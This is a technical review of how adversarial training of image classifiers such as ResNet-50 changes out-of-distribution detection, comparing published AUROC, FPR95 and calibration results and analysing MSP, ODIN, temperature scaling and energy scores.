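| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5% | 84.0% | 51.1% |
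| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 75.8% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 70.6% | 75.6% | 45.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | None | 96.6% | 92.7% | 67.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.75 | 95.5% | 86.5% | 81.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 3.5 | 93.5% | 84.3% | 75.2% |

The larger budget lowered the AUROC by 5 to 8 points on every dataset. The smaller budget had almost no effect on SVHN and a modest one on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, the smaller budget lowered accuracy by 1.1 points but AUROC by 6.2 points, so checking only accuracy after retraining can miss a large loss in detection.

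Augustin and colleagues describe adversarially trained networks as overconfident on unfamiliar images. This is true in the sense that their confidence is far above the 10% that a ten-class network would give if it were completely uncertain. It does not mean that adversarial training always raises confidence on such images. Compared with standard training, average confidence fell on both CIFAR datasets and rose on Restricted ImageNet. (All these values come after temperature scaling to minimise each network's calibration error, so the raw confidences would differ.)

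On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, detection got worse even though confidence on unfamiliar images fell. AUROC compares confidence on unfamiliar images with confidence on familiar ones, so lower average confidence on unfamiliar images does not guarantee better detection. A deployer who checks only the retrained network's confidence on unfamiliar images could wrongly conclude that the monitor has improved.

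Other details of training can affect detection more than the budget does. Augustin and colleagues also tested an existing CIFAR-10 network with the same ℓ2 budget (0.5) and accuracy (90.8%) as their own. Its AUROC was 81.8%, seven points lower. They attribute the difference to their stronger data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images such as crops and colour shifts.

### A measure that combines errors and unfamiliar inputs

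Results for eight ℓ2-robust ResNet-50s on ImageNet come from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. Like Guérin and colleagues, they judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers. Their measure is the detection error rate (DER):

DER = (right answers rejected + wrong answers accepted) / all test inputs

DER99 uses a threshold that 99% of the correctly classified training images pass. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right, and the monitor rejects 5% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The monitor then makes 40 + 100 = 140 errors, for a DER of 14%. If the classifier gets only 700 right and the rejection rates stay the same, the DER rises to 18.5%. The DER can therefore get worse just because the classifier makes more mistakes.

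Zhu and colleagues averaged DER99 over eight test sets. Four contain only new classes, so every answer on them is wrong and the DER is the share of images the monitor accepts. The other four are the ImageNet validation set and variants of it, where the DER measures error detection. The average therefore mixes two of the tasks this report keeps separate.

Small budgets had little effect on DER99. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, MSP's DER99 was 15.32% worse than on the standard network (apparently percentage points, as in the paper's other comparisons). MSP was still close to the best of the nine scores tested on the robust networks, so switching to another of them would have recovered little of the loss by this measure.

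### Losses by training strength on ImageNet

The most detailed evidence comes from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl et al.), which compares 56 ImageNet networks. All are ResNet-50s trained on the same data, so differences in detection come from the training method. None was trained specifically for OOD detection. Fifteen belong to the adversarial training series, including a control with a perturbation budget of zero.

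Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to each network, from MSP to methods that use internal activations or gradients. All of them work on a finished network without retraining it. The eight sets of unfamiliar images fall into four categories:

- **Near OOD:** SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet.
- **Far OOD:** iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.
- **Extreme OOD:** the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST.
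- **Synthetic OOD:** artificial images that probe specific weaknesses, such as the response to a sensor failure.

Some detectors have adjustable settings, and the usual defaults suit networks with standard training. Krumpl and colleagues retuned these settings for each network using held-out familiar and unfamiliar images, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the losses. Someone deploying a detector without unfamiliar images for tuning might see worse results.

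The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* gives these averages over all 21 detectors and all eight datasets:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19% | 89.07% | 42.05% |
| ℓ2, budget 0 (control) | 75.90% | 88.90% | 42.27% |
| ℓ2, 0.01 | 75.69% | 88.50% | 44.42% |
| ℓ2, 0.03 | 75.88% | 88.37% | 44.96% |
| ℓ2, 0.05 | 75.58% | 88.86% | 42.97% |
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 74.86% | 88.53% | 44.48% |
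| ℓ2, 0.25 | 74.15% | 87.90% | 46.97% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.22% | 87.50% | 48.06% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 70.50% | 85.99% | 51.61% |
| ℓ2, 3 | 62.86% | 79.85% | 65.71% |
| ℓ2, 5 | 56.15% | 74.45% | 71.33% |
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.75% | 87.25% | 48.39% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 72.13% | 85.86% | 53.04% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 69.13% | 83.42% | 58.99% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.94% | 80.26% | 65.47% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.55% | 70.62% | 73.24% |

As with calibration, the control network scores almost the same as the standard one, so the perturbations cause the losses. Up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the AUROC varies by about half a point with no clear trend. Differences that small could easily be chance variation between training runs.

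Every increase in the ℓ2 budget above 0.25 lowers the AUROC, as does every increase in the ℓ∞ series. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which RobustBench uses for ImageNet, the AUROC is 8.8 points below that of the standard network. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowers the AUROC by another 9.6 points. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, the detectors' average advantage over guessing falls by nearly half, from 39 points to 21. Of all 56 networks, the one trained at 8/255 has the lowest AUROC and the highest FPR95.

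Krumpl and colleagues ran their tests in the OpenOOD framework, so their FPR95 column probably uses its reversed definition, which is the share of familiar images flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. If so, the detectors rejected an average of 42% of familiar images on the standard network and 73% on the network trained at 8/255. The second figure is close to ODIN's 72.8% on ImageNet pictures in Song and colleagues' experiment, but the two numbers probably measure opposite kinds of error.

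AUROC also varies widely between detectors and datasets, with a standard deviation of about 10 points across their combinations in every row of the table. A deployer using one detector on one kind of unfamiliar input could therefore see a much larger or smaller loss than the average.

MSP probably loses more than the average detector. Krumpl and colleagues plotted AUROC against accuracy for each detector separately. In the range below standard accuracy, where most of the networks were adversarially trained, the relationship was steep for confidence-based scores such as MSP and modest for some scores based on distances between activations.

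In all four categories of unfamiliar input, average detection broadly improved with accuracy up to the standard network and then declined. The networks differed less on near-OOD inputs, which they all detect poorly, and often differed most on the extreme and synthetic images. Inputs that look obviously foreign to a person are therefore not a safe test of a retrained monitor, which may still reject them reliably or may have lost much of its ability to do so.

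Better calibration does not prevent these losses. Training with the smallest ℓ∞ budget improved calibration the most but still lowered the AUROC by 1.8 points. Across the adversarially trained networks, poorer calibration tends to go with poorer detection, but the correlation is weak (−0.33), so deployers need to measure detection directly.

### Why the published losses differ

In the ImageNet series, we can separate the effect of the norm from that of training strength by comparing networks with similar clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is a more useful common scale than the budget because budgets in different norms have different units. The network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 has a clean accuracy of 62.9% and an AUROC of 79.9%, almost the same as the 63.9% and 80.3% of the network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

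At equal accuracy, the ℓ2 networks with budgets from 0.5 to 5 score only 0.7 to 2.2 points higher in AUROC than the ℓ∞ networks. This comparison interpolates between the ℓ∞ networks to match accuracy. Training with the largest ℓ2 budget lowers AUROC by 14.6 points, so on ImageNet, at least, the choice of norm matters much less than the strength of adversarial training.

This helps to explain the CIFAR-10 results. Song and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget that allows long perturbations, while the ℓ2 networks on RobustBench trained against much shorter ones. Augustin and colleagues' ℓ2 results fall in between, with small losses at a budget of 0.25 and clear ones at 0.5. However, Augustin and colleagues' networks lost 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 at the same ℓ2 budget at which Croce and colleagues found little difference. Data augmentation, extra training data and the choice of standard network could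 all contribute to this disagreement.

The same budget also has different effects on different datasets. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lowers accuracy by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 in Augustin and colleagues' experiment, but by only 3 points on ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier typically receives 224 × 224 pixels, or about 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a change of the same ℓ2 length alters each value much less on average.

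Reported losses also differ because of the choice of measure. The same budget can appear to cause a small loss by AUROC but a large one at a fixed threshold. At an ℓ2 budget of 1 on ImageNet, the average AUROC falls by 3.1 points and the FPR95 rises by 9.6 points, while Zhu and colleagues found a change of about 15 points in MSP's DER99. Both teams cite the same earlier work on robust ImageNet networks, so they may have tested the same network, but the three figures cover different detectors and test images.

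Extra classification mistakes explain only a small part of the increase in DER99. In Krumpl and colleagues' data, an ℓ2 budget of 1 lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. If accuracy fell by the same amount on all four of Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet test sets, the extra mistakes could raise average DER99 over the eight sets by at most 2.9 points. Most of the increase must come from changes in which answers the monitor accepts.

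The size of the loss also depends on the standard network used for comparison. Several modern training recipes raise accuracy but make detection worse. The newer TorchVision recipe gives a ResNet-50 an accuracy of 80.9% but an average AUROC of only 74.3%. CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from two photographs, gives an accuracy of 78.6% and an average AUROC of 79.7%. A network adversarially trained at 4/255 would seem to improve detection compared with either of these, but it loses almost nine points of AUROC compared with the original ResNet-50 recipe. A deployer should therefore compare the robust network with the one it will replace.

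### Newer methods and other kinds of classifier

More recent studies often combine results for unmodified and attacked inputs in a single score. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) propose adversarial training that aims to keep familiar and unfamiliar images apart in the network's internal representation. They trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used six other datasets as unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, they report an AUROC 7.47% better than that of the strongest earlier defence. That figure averages one condition without an attack and five with attacks, so it does not separately measure the improvement on unmodified inputs.

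The comparisons of standard and adversarial training above all use convolutional image classifiers, which build up their features from small patches of the image. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information from all of them. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNet-50s but no better at detecting unfamiliar images. None of the four had adversarial training, so the results do not show how much detection a transformer would lose from it. The comparisons also do not cover text classifiers or image-text models such as CLIP. Anyone deploying such a model would need to measure the loss directly, since the ResNet figures may not apply.

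## Why familiar and unfamiliar inputs become harder to tell apart

Adversarial training could make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect by lowering accuracy, by shrinking the gaps between logits, or by making familiar and unfamiliar images produce similar activations inside the network. Lower accuracy measurably worsens detection but explains only a small part of the decline. Smaller logit gaps are also well documented, but they hurt detection only if they make the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. The evidence for similar activations is suggestive at best. Common networks also become highly confident on inputs far from their training data, a proven weakness that exists with or without adversarial training.

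### Lost accuracy

MSP is usually low on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so a confidence monitor can easily flag them as unfamiliar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that MSP separated correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 90.72%, but the AUROC was only 67.70% for misclassified familiar images.

A less accurate network has more images in the second group. AUROC compares random pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In each pair, the classifier is right about the familiar input with probability a, its accuracy, so the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

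AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(incorrect)

The standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.2%, and the one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has 54.6%. If the two group values stay fixed, the formula gives:

- **Standard:** 0.762 × 90.72% + 0.238 × 67.70% = 85.2%
- **Adversarially trained:** 0.546 × 90.72% + 0.454 × 67.70% = 80.3%

The extra mistakes alone would lower MSP's AUROC by about 5 points. Between the same two networks, the average AUROC of all 21 detectors fell by 18 points. Most of those detectors depend less on correctness than MSP does. Their average gap between the two groups is only about 10 points, so by the same calculation, lost accuracy accounts for about 2 of the 18 points.

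The group values are averages over 56 networks, and the gap between them varies across networks. It almost disappears in those trained with CutMix or with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. No gap could explain the whole loss in AUROC. For the 21.6-point fall in accuracy alone to lower AUROC by 18 points, the gap would have to be about 85 points. The standard network's AUROC for correctly classified images would then have to be about 109%, which is impossible, so at least one of the group values must also have fallen.

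Krumpl and colleagues found that among networks less accurate than the standard one, most of which were adversarially trained, those with lower accuracy also tended to be worse at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. This was true both for familiar images the networks classified correctly and for those they misclassified.

If adversarial training only added mistakes and left the scores unchanged, the values for both groups would tend to rise. When a network begins to misclassify the images it had classified correctly with the least confidence, those images leave a group in which they scored low and join one in which they score fairly high. Both values fell instead, which suggests that adversarial training also changes the scores of familiar images relative to unfamiliar ones.

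### Smaller logit gaps

Adversarial training shrinks the gap between the top logit and the others, as it did for the linear classifier. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) calls this surprising, because an attack succeeds by closing the gap, so a defence might be expected to widen it. But smaller gaps are consistent with the higher error rate under attack.

Lower confidence does not harm detection by itself. Suppose a monitor's scores follow one normal distribution for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar inputs. The table compares two ways the average scores could halve. The last column uses a new threshold in each row that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

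| Case | Familiar scores | Unfamiliar scores | AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Mean 4, SD 1 | Mean 2, SD 1 | 92% | 36% |
| Every score halved | Mean 2, SD 0.5 | Mean 1, SD 0.5 | 92% | 36% |
| Means halved, same spread | Mean 2, SD 1 | Mean 1, SD 1 | 76% | 74% |

Halving every score keeps all the inputs in the same order, so a monitor with a new threshold works as well as before. In the last row, the average scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs move closer together, but the scores within each group remain just as spread out. As a result, the two distributions overlap more, and the monitor accepts twice as many unfamiliar inputs.

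Measurements on familiar images show that adversarial training does more than rescale all logits by the same factor. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three random seeds per setting. After standard training, the gaps between the top two logits were large, and their distribution was fairly symmetric around the mean. After adversarial training, the distribution peaked at zero, and few gaps were larger than five.

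Seguin and colleagues also ranked the CIFAR-10 test images within each class by confidence. For 11.8% of images, the ranks in a standard network and an adversarially trained one differed by more than half the possible range. Between two adversarially trained networks, the ranks differed this much for only about 1.1% of images. Ranking by logit gave similar results, and those rankings would not have changed if adversarial training had only divided every logit by the same number.

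The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, while the standard networks were confident about a wider variety of pictures. This could affect detection because a handwritten digit also has a plain background, so an adversarially trained network might be too confident about it. Song and colleagues' results fit this idea, since ODIN accepted far more digits after adversarial training, but they did not test the explanation.

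The peak at zero suggests another reason the scores overlap more. The gap between the top two logits cannot be negative, so a familiar image with a gap near zero has almost the lowest possible score, and no unfamiliar image can score clearly below it. Many of these familiar images are probably misclassified, because a small gap means that another class scored almost as high as the predicted one. The accuracy effect and the margin effect therefore involve some of the same images, so their contributions cannot simply be added.

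Robust networks also do not always have small gaps. Late in adversarial training, the top logits on training images became large and nearly symmetric again while the network stayed robust, but the top logits on test images remained heavily skewed.

All these measurements concern familiar images. To show that smaller gaps cause the loss of detection, researchers would also need to measure how the scores of unfamiliar images change in the same networks. Krumpl and colleagues say that adversarial training compresses logit margins, but they plotted familiar and unfamiliar logits only for the standard network and three other training recipes. They used photographs from iNaturalist as the unfamiliar images:

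| Training | FPR95 of the largest logit |
|---|---|
| Standard | 30.6% |
| MixUp | 57.7% |
| CutMix | 70.9% |
| Newer TorchVision recipe | 77.5% |

The distributions of the largest logit became narrower and overlapped more from one row to the next. All three recipes gave higher accuracy than standard training, so overlap can grow without a loss of accuracy. These results make the margin explanation plausible for adversarial training but do not establish it, because the recipes also change training in other ways.

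### Overlapping features

The final layer computes the logits from the network's features, which are the activations of the layer before it. If images of an apple and an airplane have nearly the same features, they also have nearly the same logits, and no score based on the output can separate them, so overlapping features would explain the overlapping scores.

Song and colleagues attribute the losses they measured on CIFAR-10 to robust features, which they concluded are less able to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They plotted the activations of the last convolutional layer with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the unfamiliar ones after standard training, but the two overlapped considerably after adversarial training.

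The plots suggest that familiar and unfamiliar images have moved closer together, but they cannot prove that the two are inseparable. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two discards most of the information, so points that overlap in the plot may be separate in the original space. The distances between clusters are also unreliable, and the plot can change with the method's settings and random starting point.

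Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also overlap in a plot without adversarial training. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) projects the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network onto three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are mixed in that plot. A before-and-after comparison like Song and colleagues' is more informative than a single plot, but its result still depends on the projection.

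The Mahalanobis results are stronger evidence because that detector uses the activations themselves. It did much worse on the ImageNet photographs, which shows that they became harder to separate from familiar images by distance. The handwritten digits remained easy to separate, so feature overlap can't fully explain why ODIN failed on them.

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) measures how tightly the features of each class cluster. In neural collapse, which often appears late in standard training, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class centres spread out evenly to form a simplex. Adversarial training also produced a simplex, which withstood attacks, but the features within each class varied more. With TRADES, the collapse was much weaker, even though the networks fitted the training data equally well.

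Wider clusters could plausibly harm detection. If the features of a class spread twice as far from its centre, a boundary that contains 95% of them must lie twice as far out, and more unfamiliar inputs may fall inside it. That depends on where the features of unfamiliar inputs lie, which the clustering results don't show because they cover only natural and attacked images of known classes.

Energy offers another way to study the problem. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) shows that the logits z of an ordinary classifier also define a score for how typical an input is:

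E(x) = − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Lower energy means the model treats the input as more typical. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) give identical softmax probabilities, but their energies are −4.07 and −14.07. Cross-entropy depends only on those probabilities, so neither standard nor adversarial training directly controls the energy.

Adversarial training also changes the energy indirectly. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) finds that the energy becomes flat around real images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) finds that robust classifiers give clean and attacked images nearly indistinguishable energies. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, 2024) finds that attacks that aim for any wrong class, rather than a particular one, produce images with lower energy than the originals, which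 means the network scores the attacked images as more typical by this measure.

These results don't establish that robust networks treat a wide range of inputs as familiar, because they compare familiar images with slightly altered copies, which are much closer together than an airplane and an apple. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) cites contrary evidence from earlier work, in which adversarial training improved the OOD detection of energy-based models. Such models are trained to control their energy as well as their class probabilities, so the improvement may not carry over to an ordinary robust classifier. The energy results therefore don't settle why familiar and unfamiliar inputs become harder to tell apart.

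### High confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of classifiers becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data, when ideally it would become less confident. Their theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. This includes the ResNets in the earlier experiments.

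A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a, where each row of the matrix V belongs to one class. Suppose that no region has a matrix with two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, and for any η > 0, there is a scaling factor α > 0 and a class k such that

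exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(αx)) ≥ 1 − η

As α grows, the confidence approaches 1. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on V very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin through x. Each region is convex, so a line that leaves a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. The classes have different rows in V, so for almost every direction one logit grows faster than all the others, and its lead increases without limit.

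For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.1α. At α = 10 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At α = 100 the gap is 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%. If adversarial training halved the rate of growth, the network would reach that confidence at α = 200. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature also delays high confidence without preventing it.

Radial basis function networks do not have this problem, because each unit responds only to inputs near a particular training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so the network assigns the classes almost equal probability. The weakness therefore comes from the ReLU architecture.

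The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested whether the problem still appears within the valid range. They scaled up images of random noise until networks with standard training were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then set any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. On each of the four datasets tested, the network's confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

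Adversarial training does not fix this weakness because it constrains the network only near the training images. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take at most 17 of the 256 possible levels. The allowed regions around all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images together contain fewer than one in 10³⁶⁰⁰ possible images.

Training on such a tiny share of the possible images can still change the network's behaviour on other images as a side effect, because the same weights process every input. *HALO* (2025) illustrates the problem with two classes and two groups of outliers placed in separate squares on a plane. In this example, a network could classify the known classes and detect the outliers perfectly, even under attack. The example suggests that adversarial training on the known classes does not achieve this unless training also includes attacked outliers.

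The theorem applies equally to standard and adversarially trained networks, so it can't explain why detection gets worse after adversarial training. But it shows that a ReLU network that is robust near the training images can still be confident far from them.

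## What temperature scaling and related adjustments can repair

Temperature scaling can correct much of a robust network's underconfidence by adjusting a single parameter. It improves detection only if it changes how the monitor ranks inputs, which it cannot do when there are only two classes. ODIN, the maximum logit and the energy score use information in the logits that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) discards, but they still depend on the network's final layer, so they share part of MSP's weakness.

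### Two uses of temperature

For calibration, an engineer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss or ECE on held-out familiar images with known labels. This value is usually close to 1. For detection, the engineer chooses the T that best separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, which can be far larger. Liang and colleagues used T = 1000 on one of their networks. At that temperature, logits of (4, 1, 0) give an MSP of 0.334, barely above the one-third of a uniform prediction over three classes, so the score is useful for ranking inputs but can't be read as a level of confidence.

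An underconfident network needs a calibration temperature below 1, because dividing by a number smaller than 1 widens the gaps between logits. In the linear example, adversarial training changed the classifier from f(x) = 2x to f(x) = x. Setting T = 0.5 doubles the gap back to 2x and restores perfect calibration on clean inputs. At x = 1, confidence rises from 0.73 to the correct 0.88. Accuracy stays at 84.1%, and how well confidence separates right from wrong answers doesn't change.

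Most robust networks on RobustBench need a T below 1, and rescaling closes much but not all of their calibration gap to standard networks. But in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), every CIFAR-10 network was overconfident, including the adversarially trained ones, and most needed temperatures between 1.2 and 1.5. Weak adversarial training could explain this, since small perturbation budgets on ImageNet seemed to remove only part of the original overconfidence. An engineer should therefore fit T for each network rather than assume the direction of the correction.

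### What temperature does to the ranking

With two classes, MSP depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

A larger gap gives a higher MSP at every temperature, so changing T never reorders the inputs. The AUROC stays the same, and so does the FPR95 once the engineer resets the threshold.

With three or more classes, the order can change. The table gives the MSP of two inputs at four temperatures:

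| T | Logits (5, 4.5, −5) | Logits (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The first input has a strong runner-up and a third class far behind. At a low temperature, the score depends mostly on the runner-up, so the second input scores higher. At a high temperature, the third class also affects the score, and the first input scores higher. The order switches at about T = 1.45, so even a mild calibration temperature can change a ranking.

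An expansion for large T shows what the score becomes. With K classes, a top logit z_max and a mean logit z̄,

MSP ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T)

Once T is large, the ranking depends only on how far the top logit is above the mean logit. This gap is 3.5 for the first input and 1 for the second. Raising T further shrinks every score without reordering the inputs. Liang and colleagues saw little change in detection above T = 100 and proved that the detection error approaches a constant.

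They also explain why the high-temperature ranking suits detection. For familiar images, their DenseNet's top logit was further above the others than for unfamiliar images, and the other logits were more spread out. For a photograph of a dog, for example, the "cat" logit was close behind "dog", while "car" and "truck" were far below. For a picture from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was large and the rest were close together. At T = 1, the strong runner-up lowers the dog photograph's MSP, much as it does for the first input in the table. A large T reduces this effect.

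An underconfident robust network may need a lower temperature for calibration but a higher one for detection. Setting the temperature T below 1 corrects the stated confidence, but it also makes the ranking of inputs depend more on the runner-up class's logit. A deployer can avoid this conflict by using one temperature for the confidence shown to users and another for the out-of-distribution detector.

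Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, so it could completely undo the effect of adversarial training only if that effect were also to divide every logit by a single number. The rankings measured by Seguin and colleagues rule this out.

### Calibration is a poor guide to detection

Among the adversarially trained networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the Spearman correlation between ECE and AUROC was only −0.33. Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Across all 56 networks, it was −0.17. Networks trained with other methods, such as data augmentation or self-supervised learning, showed little or no correlation.

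Individual networks show how misleading calibration can be:

| Training | ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.62% | 89.07% |
| An improved recipe (timm D) | 2.97% | 83.47% |
| Frozen random filters | 2.91% | 79.83% |
| MixUp | 20.40% | 84.13% |

The network with frozen random filters is better calibrated than the standard one, but its AUROC is nine points lower. MixUp has an ECE about seven times that of timm D, but it detects out-of-distribution inputs slightly better.

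These correlations pool results from 21 detectors, not just MSP, and several kinds of unfamiliar input, which adds a lot of variation unrelated to calibration. Averaging each adversarially trained network's published AUROC figures over all detectors and datasets gives a stronger correlation of about −0.63. Most of this correlation comes from the five networks with an ECE above 4%, all trained with large budgets. Among the ten networks with an ECE of 3.5% or less, the correlation is weakly positive, about 0.27.

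The strength of adversarial training probably affects both calibration and detection, since large budgets worsen the two together. Correcting calibration afterwards does not undo the harm to detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also tested MSP with a calibration temperature as a separate detector. On average across the 56 networks, it ranked in the lower part of the 21 detectors, as plain MSP did.

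### How ODIN works

For each image, ODIN applies its temperature scaling and input change in these steps:

1. Run the image through the network and note the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of the log of that class's probability, at temperature T, with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step m in the direction that raises the probability.
4. Run the changed image through the network and compute its MSP at temperature T.
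5. Accept the image if this score is above the threshold, and otherwise raise an alarm.

The classifier's answer still comes from the original image. Compared with plain MSP, the monitor needs one extra forward pass and one backward pass.

The third step is an adversarial attack in reverse. PGD moves pixels to lower the probability of the correct label, while ODIN moves them to raise the probability of whichever class the network already predicts. For a small step, the effect is approximately:

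log MSP(changed image) ≈ log MSP(original image) + m · ‖∇ₓ log MSP‖₁

The last factor is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixel values, so an image's score rises more if the network responds strongly to small changes in the image. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images usually had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones, even when both started with the same MSP. The step therefore raises the scores of familiar images more, which widens the gap between the two groups. If the step is too large, the approximation fails and detection can get worse.

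On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN with temperature T = 1000 and step size m = 0.0012 cut the FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures from 34.7% to 4.3%. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that step is about a third of one brightness level. The gain was smaller on a Wide ResNet, where the FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

ODIN helped much less with near-OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs. ODIN lowered the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% on those 20 classes, compared with a drop from 72.9% to 22.7% for the same network on cropped Tiny ImageNet images.

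They chose T and m using 1,000 unfamiliar images from each test dataset, although they report that the choice of images appeared unimportant. All their networks had standard training.

### Whether adversarial training removes ODIN's advantage

Adversarial training could weaken ODIN's input step because it penalises the strong response to small image changes that the step uses. A network withstands such changes when its output near the image is fairly flat. In the linear example, adversarial training halved the slope of f(x). Robust networks on RobustBench also respond more smoothly to small changes in familiar images than a standard network does.

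A flatter response hurts ODIN only if it reduces the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. At large T, ODIN ranks images approximately by this sum:

(z_max − z̄) + m · ‖∇ₓ(z_max − z̄)‖₁

Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a lead of 3, with total gradients of 1,000 and 500. A step of 0.0012 raises their scores to 4.2 and 3.6, so the monitor can separate them. If both gradients fell to 250, both scores would be 3.3 and the separation would disappear. If the gradients instead fell in proportion, to 500 and 250, doubling the step would restore the original separation.

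Adversarial training directly flattens the network's response around familiar images, and flattens it around unfamiliar ones only as a side effect. The gradient could therefore shrink more around familiar images, which would remove or reverse ODIN's advantage. ODIN's large losses on Song and colleagues' adversarially trained network are consistent with this hypothesis, but they do not isolate the cause, because adversarial training also changes the logits in the first term.

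In the ImageNet comparison, Krumpl and colleagues retuned ODIN for every network, choosing T from 1, 10, 100 and 1000 and the input step from 0.0014 and 0.0028. They did not include a step of zero, so the results also do not show how much the input change contributed. A direct test would compare ODIN with and without the step on matched networks and measure the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images in each. It should also include larger steps, in case adversarial training has reduced all the gradients in proportion.

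### Entropy, maximum logit and energy

Replacing MSP with another output score is even simpler than ODIN, since it needs no gradient. These are the main candidates:

| Score | Formula | An alarm follows when it is |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | maxᵢ pᵢ | Low |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ | High |
| Maximum logit | maxᵢ zᵢ | Low |
| Energy | −ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) | High |

Three sets of logits show how they differ. The third is the second with 5 added to every logit:

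| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4.5, −5) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 5 | −5.47 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 2 | −2.37 |
| (7, 5.5, 5.5) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 7 | −7.37 |

Entropy shares MSP's weakness most directly because it uses the same probabilities. With two classes, it ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. With more classes, it can rank them differently, as the first two rows show, but it cannot recover information that the softmax discards. *One Model, Many Behaviors* includes GEN, a generalised form of entropy. GEN's detection performance fell steeply on the less accurate networks, as MSP's did.

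The maximum logit and the energy keep the overall level of the logits, so they distinguish the last two rows. They are closely related:

ln MSP = maximum logit + energy

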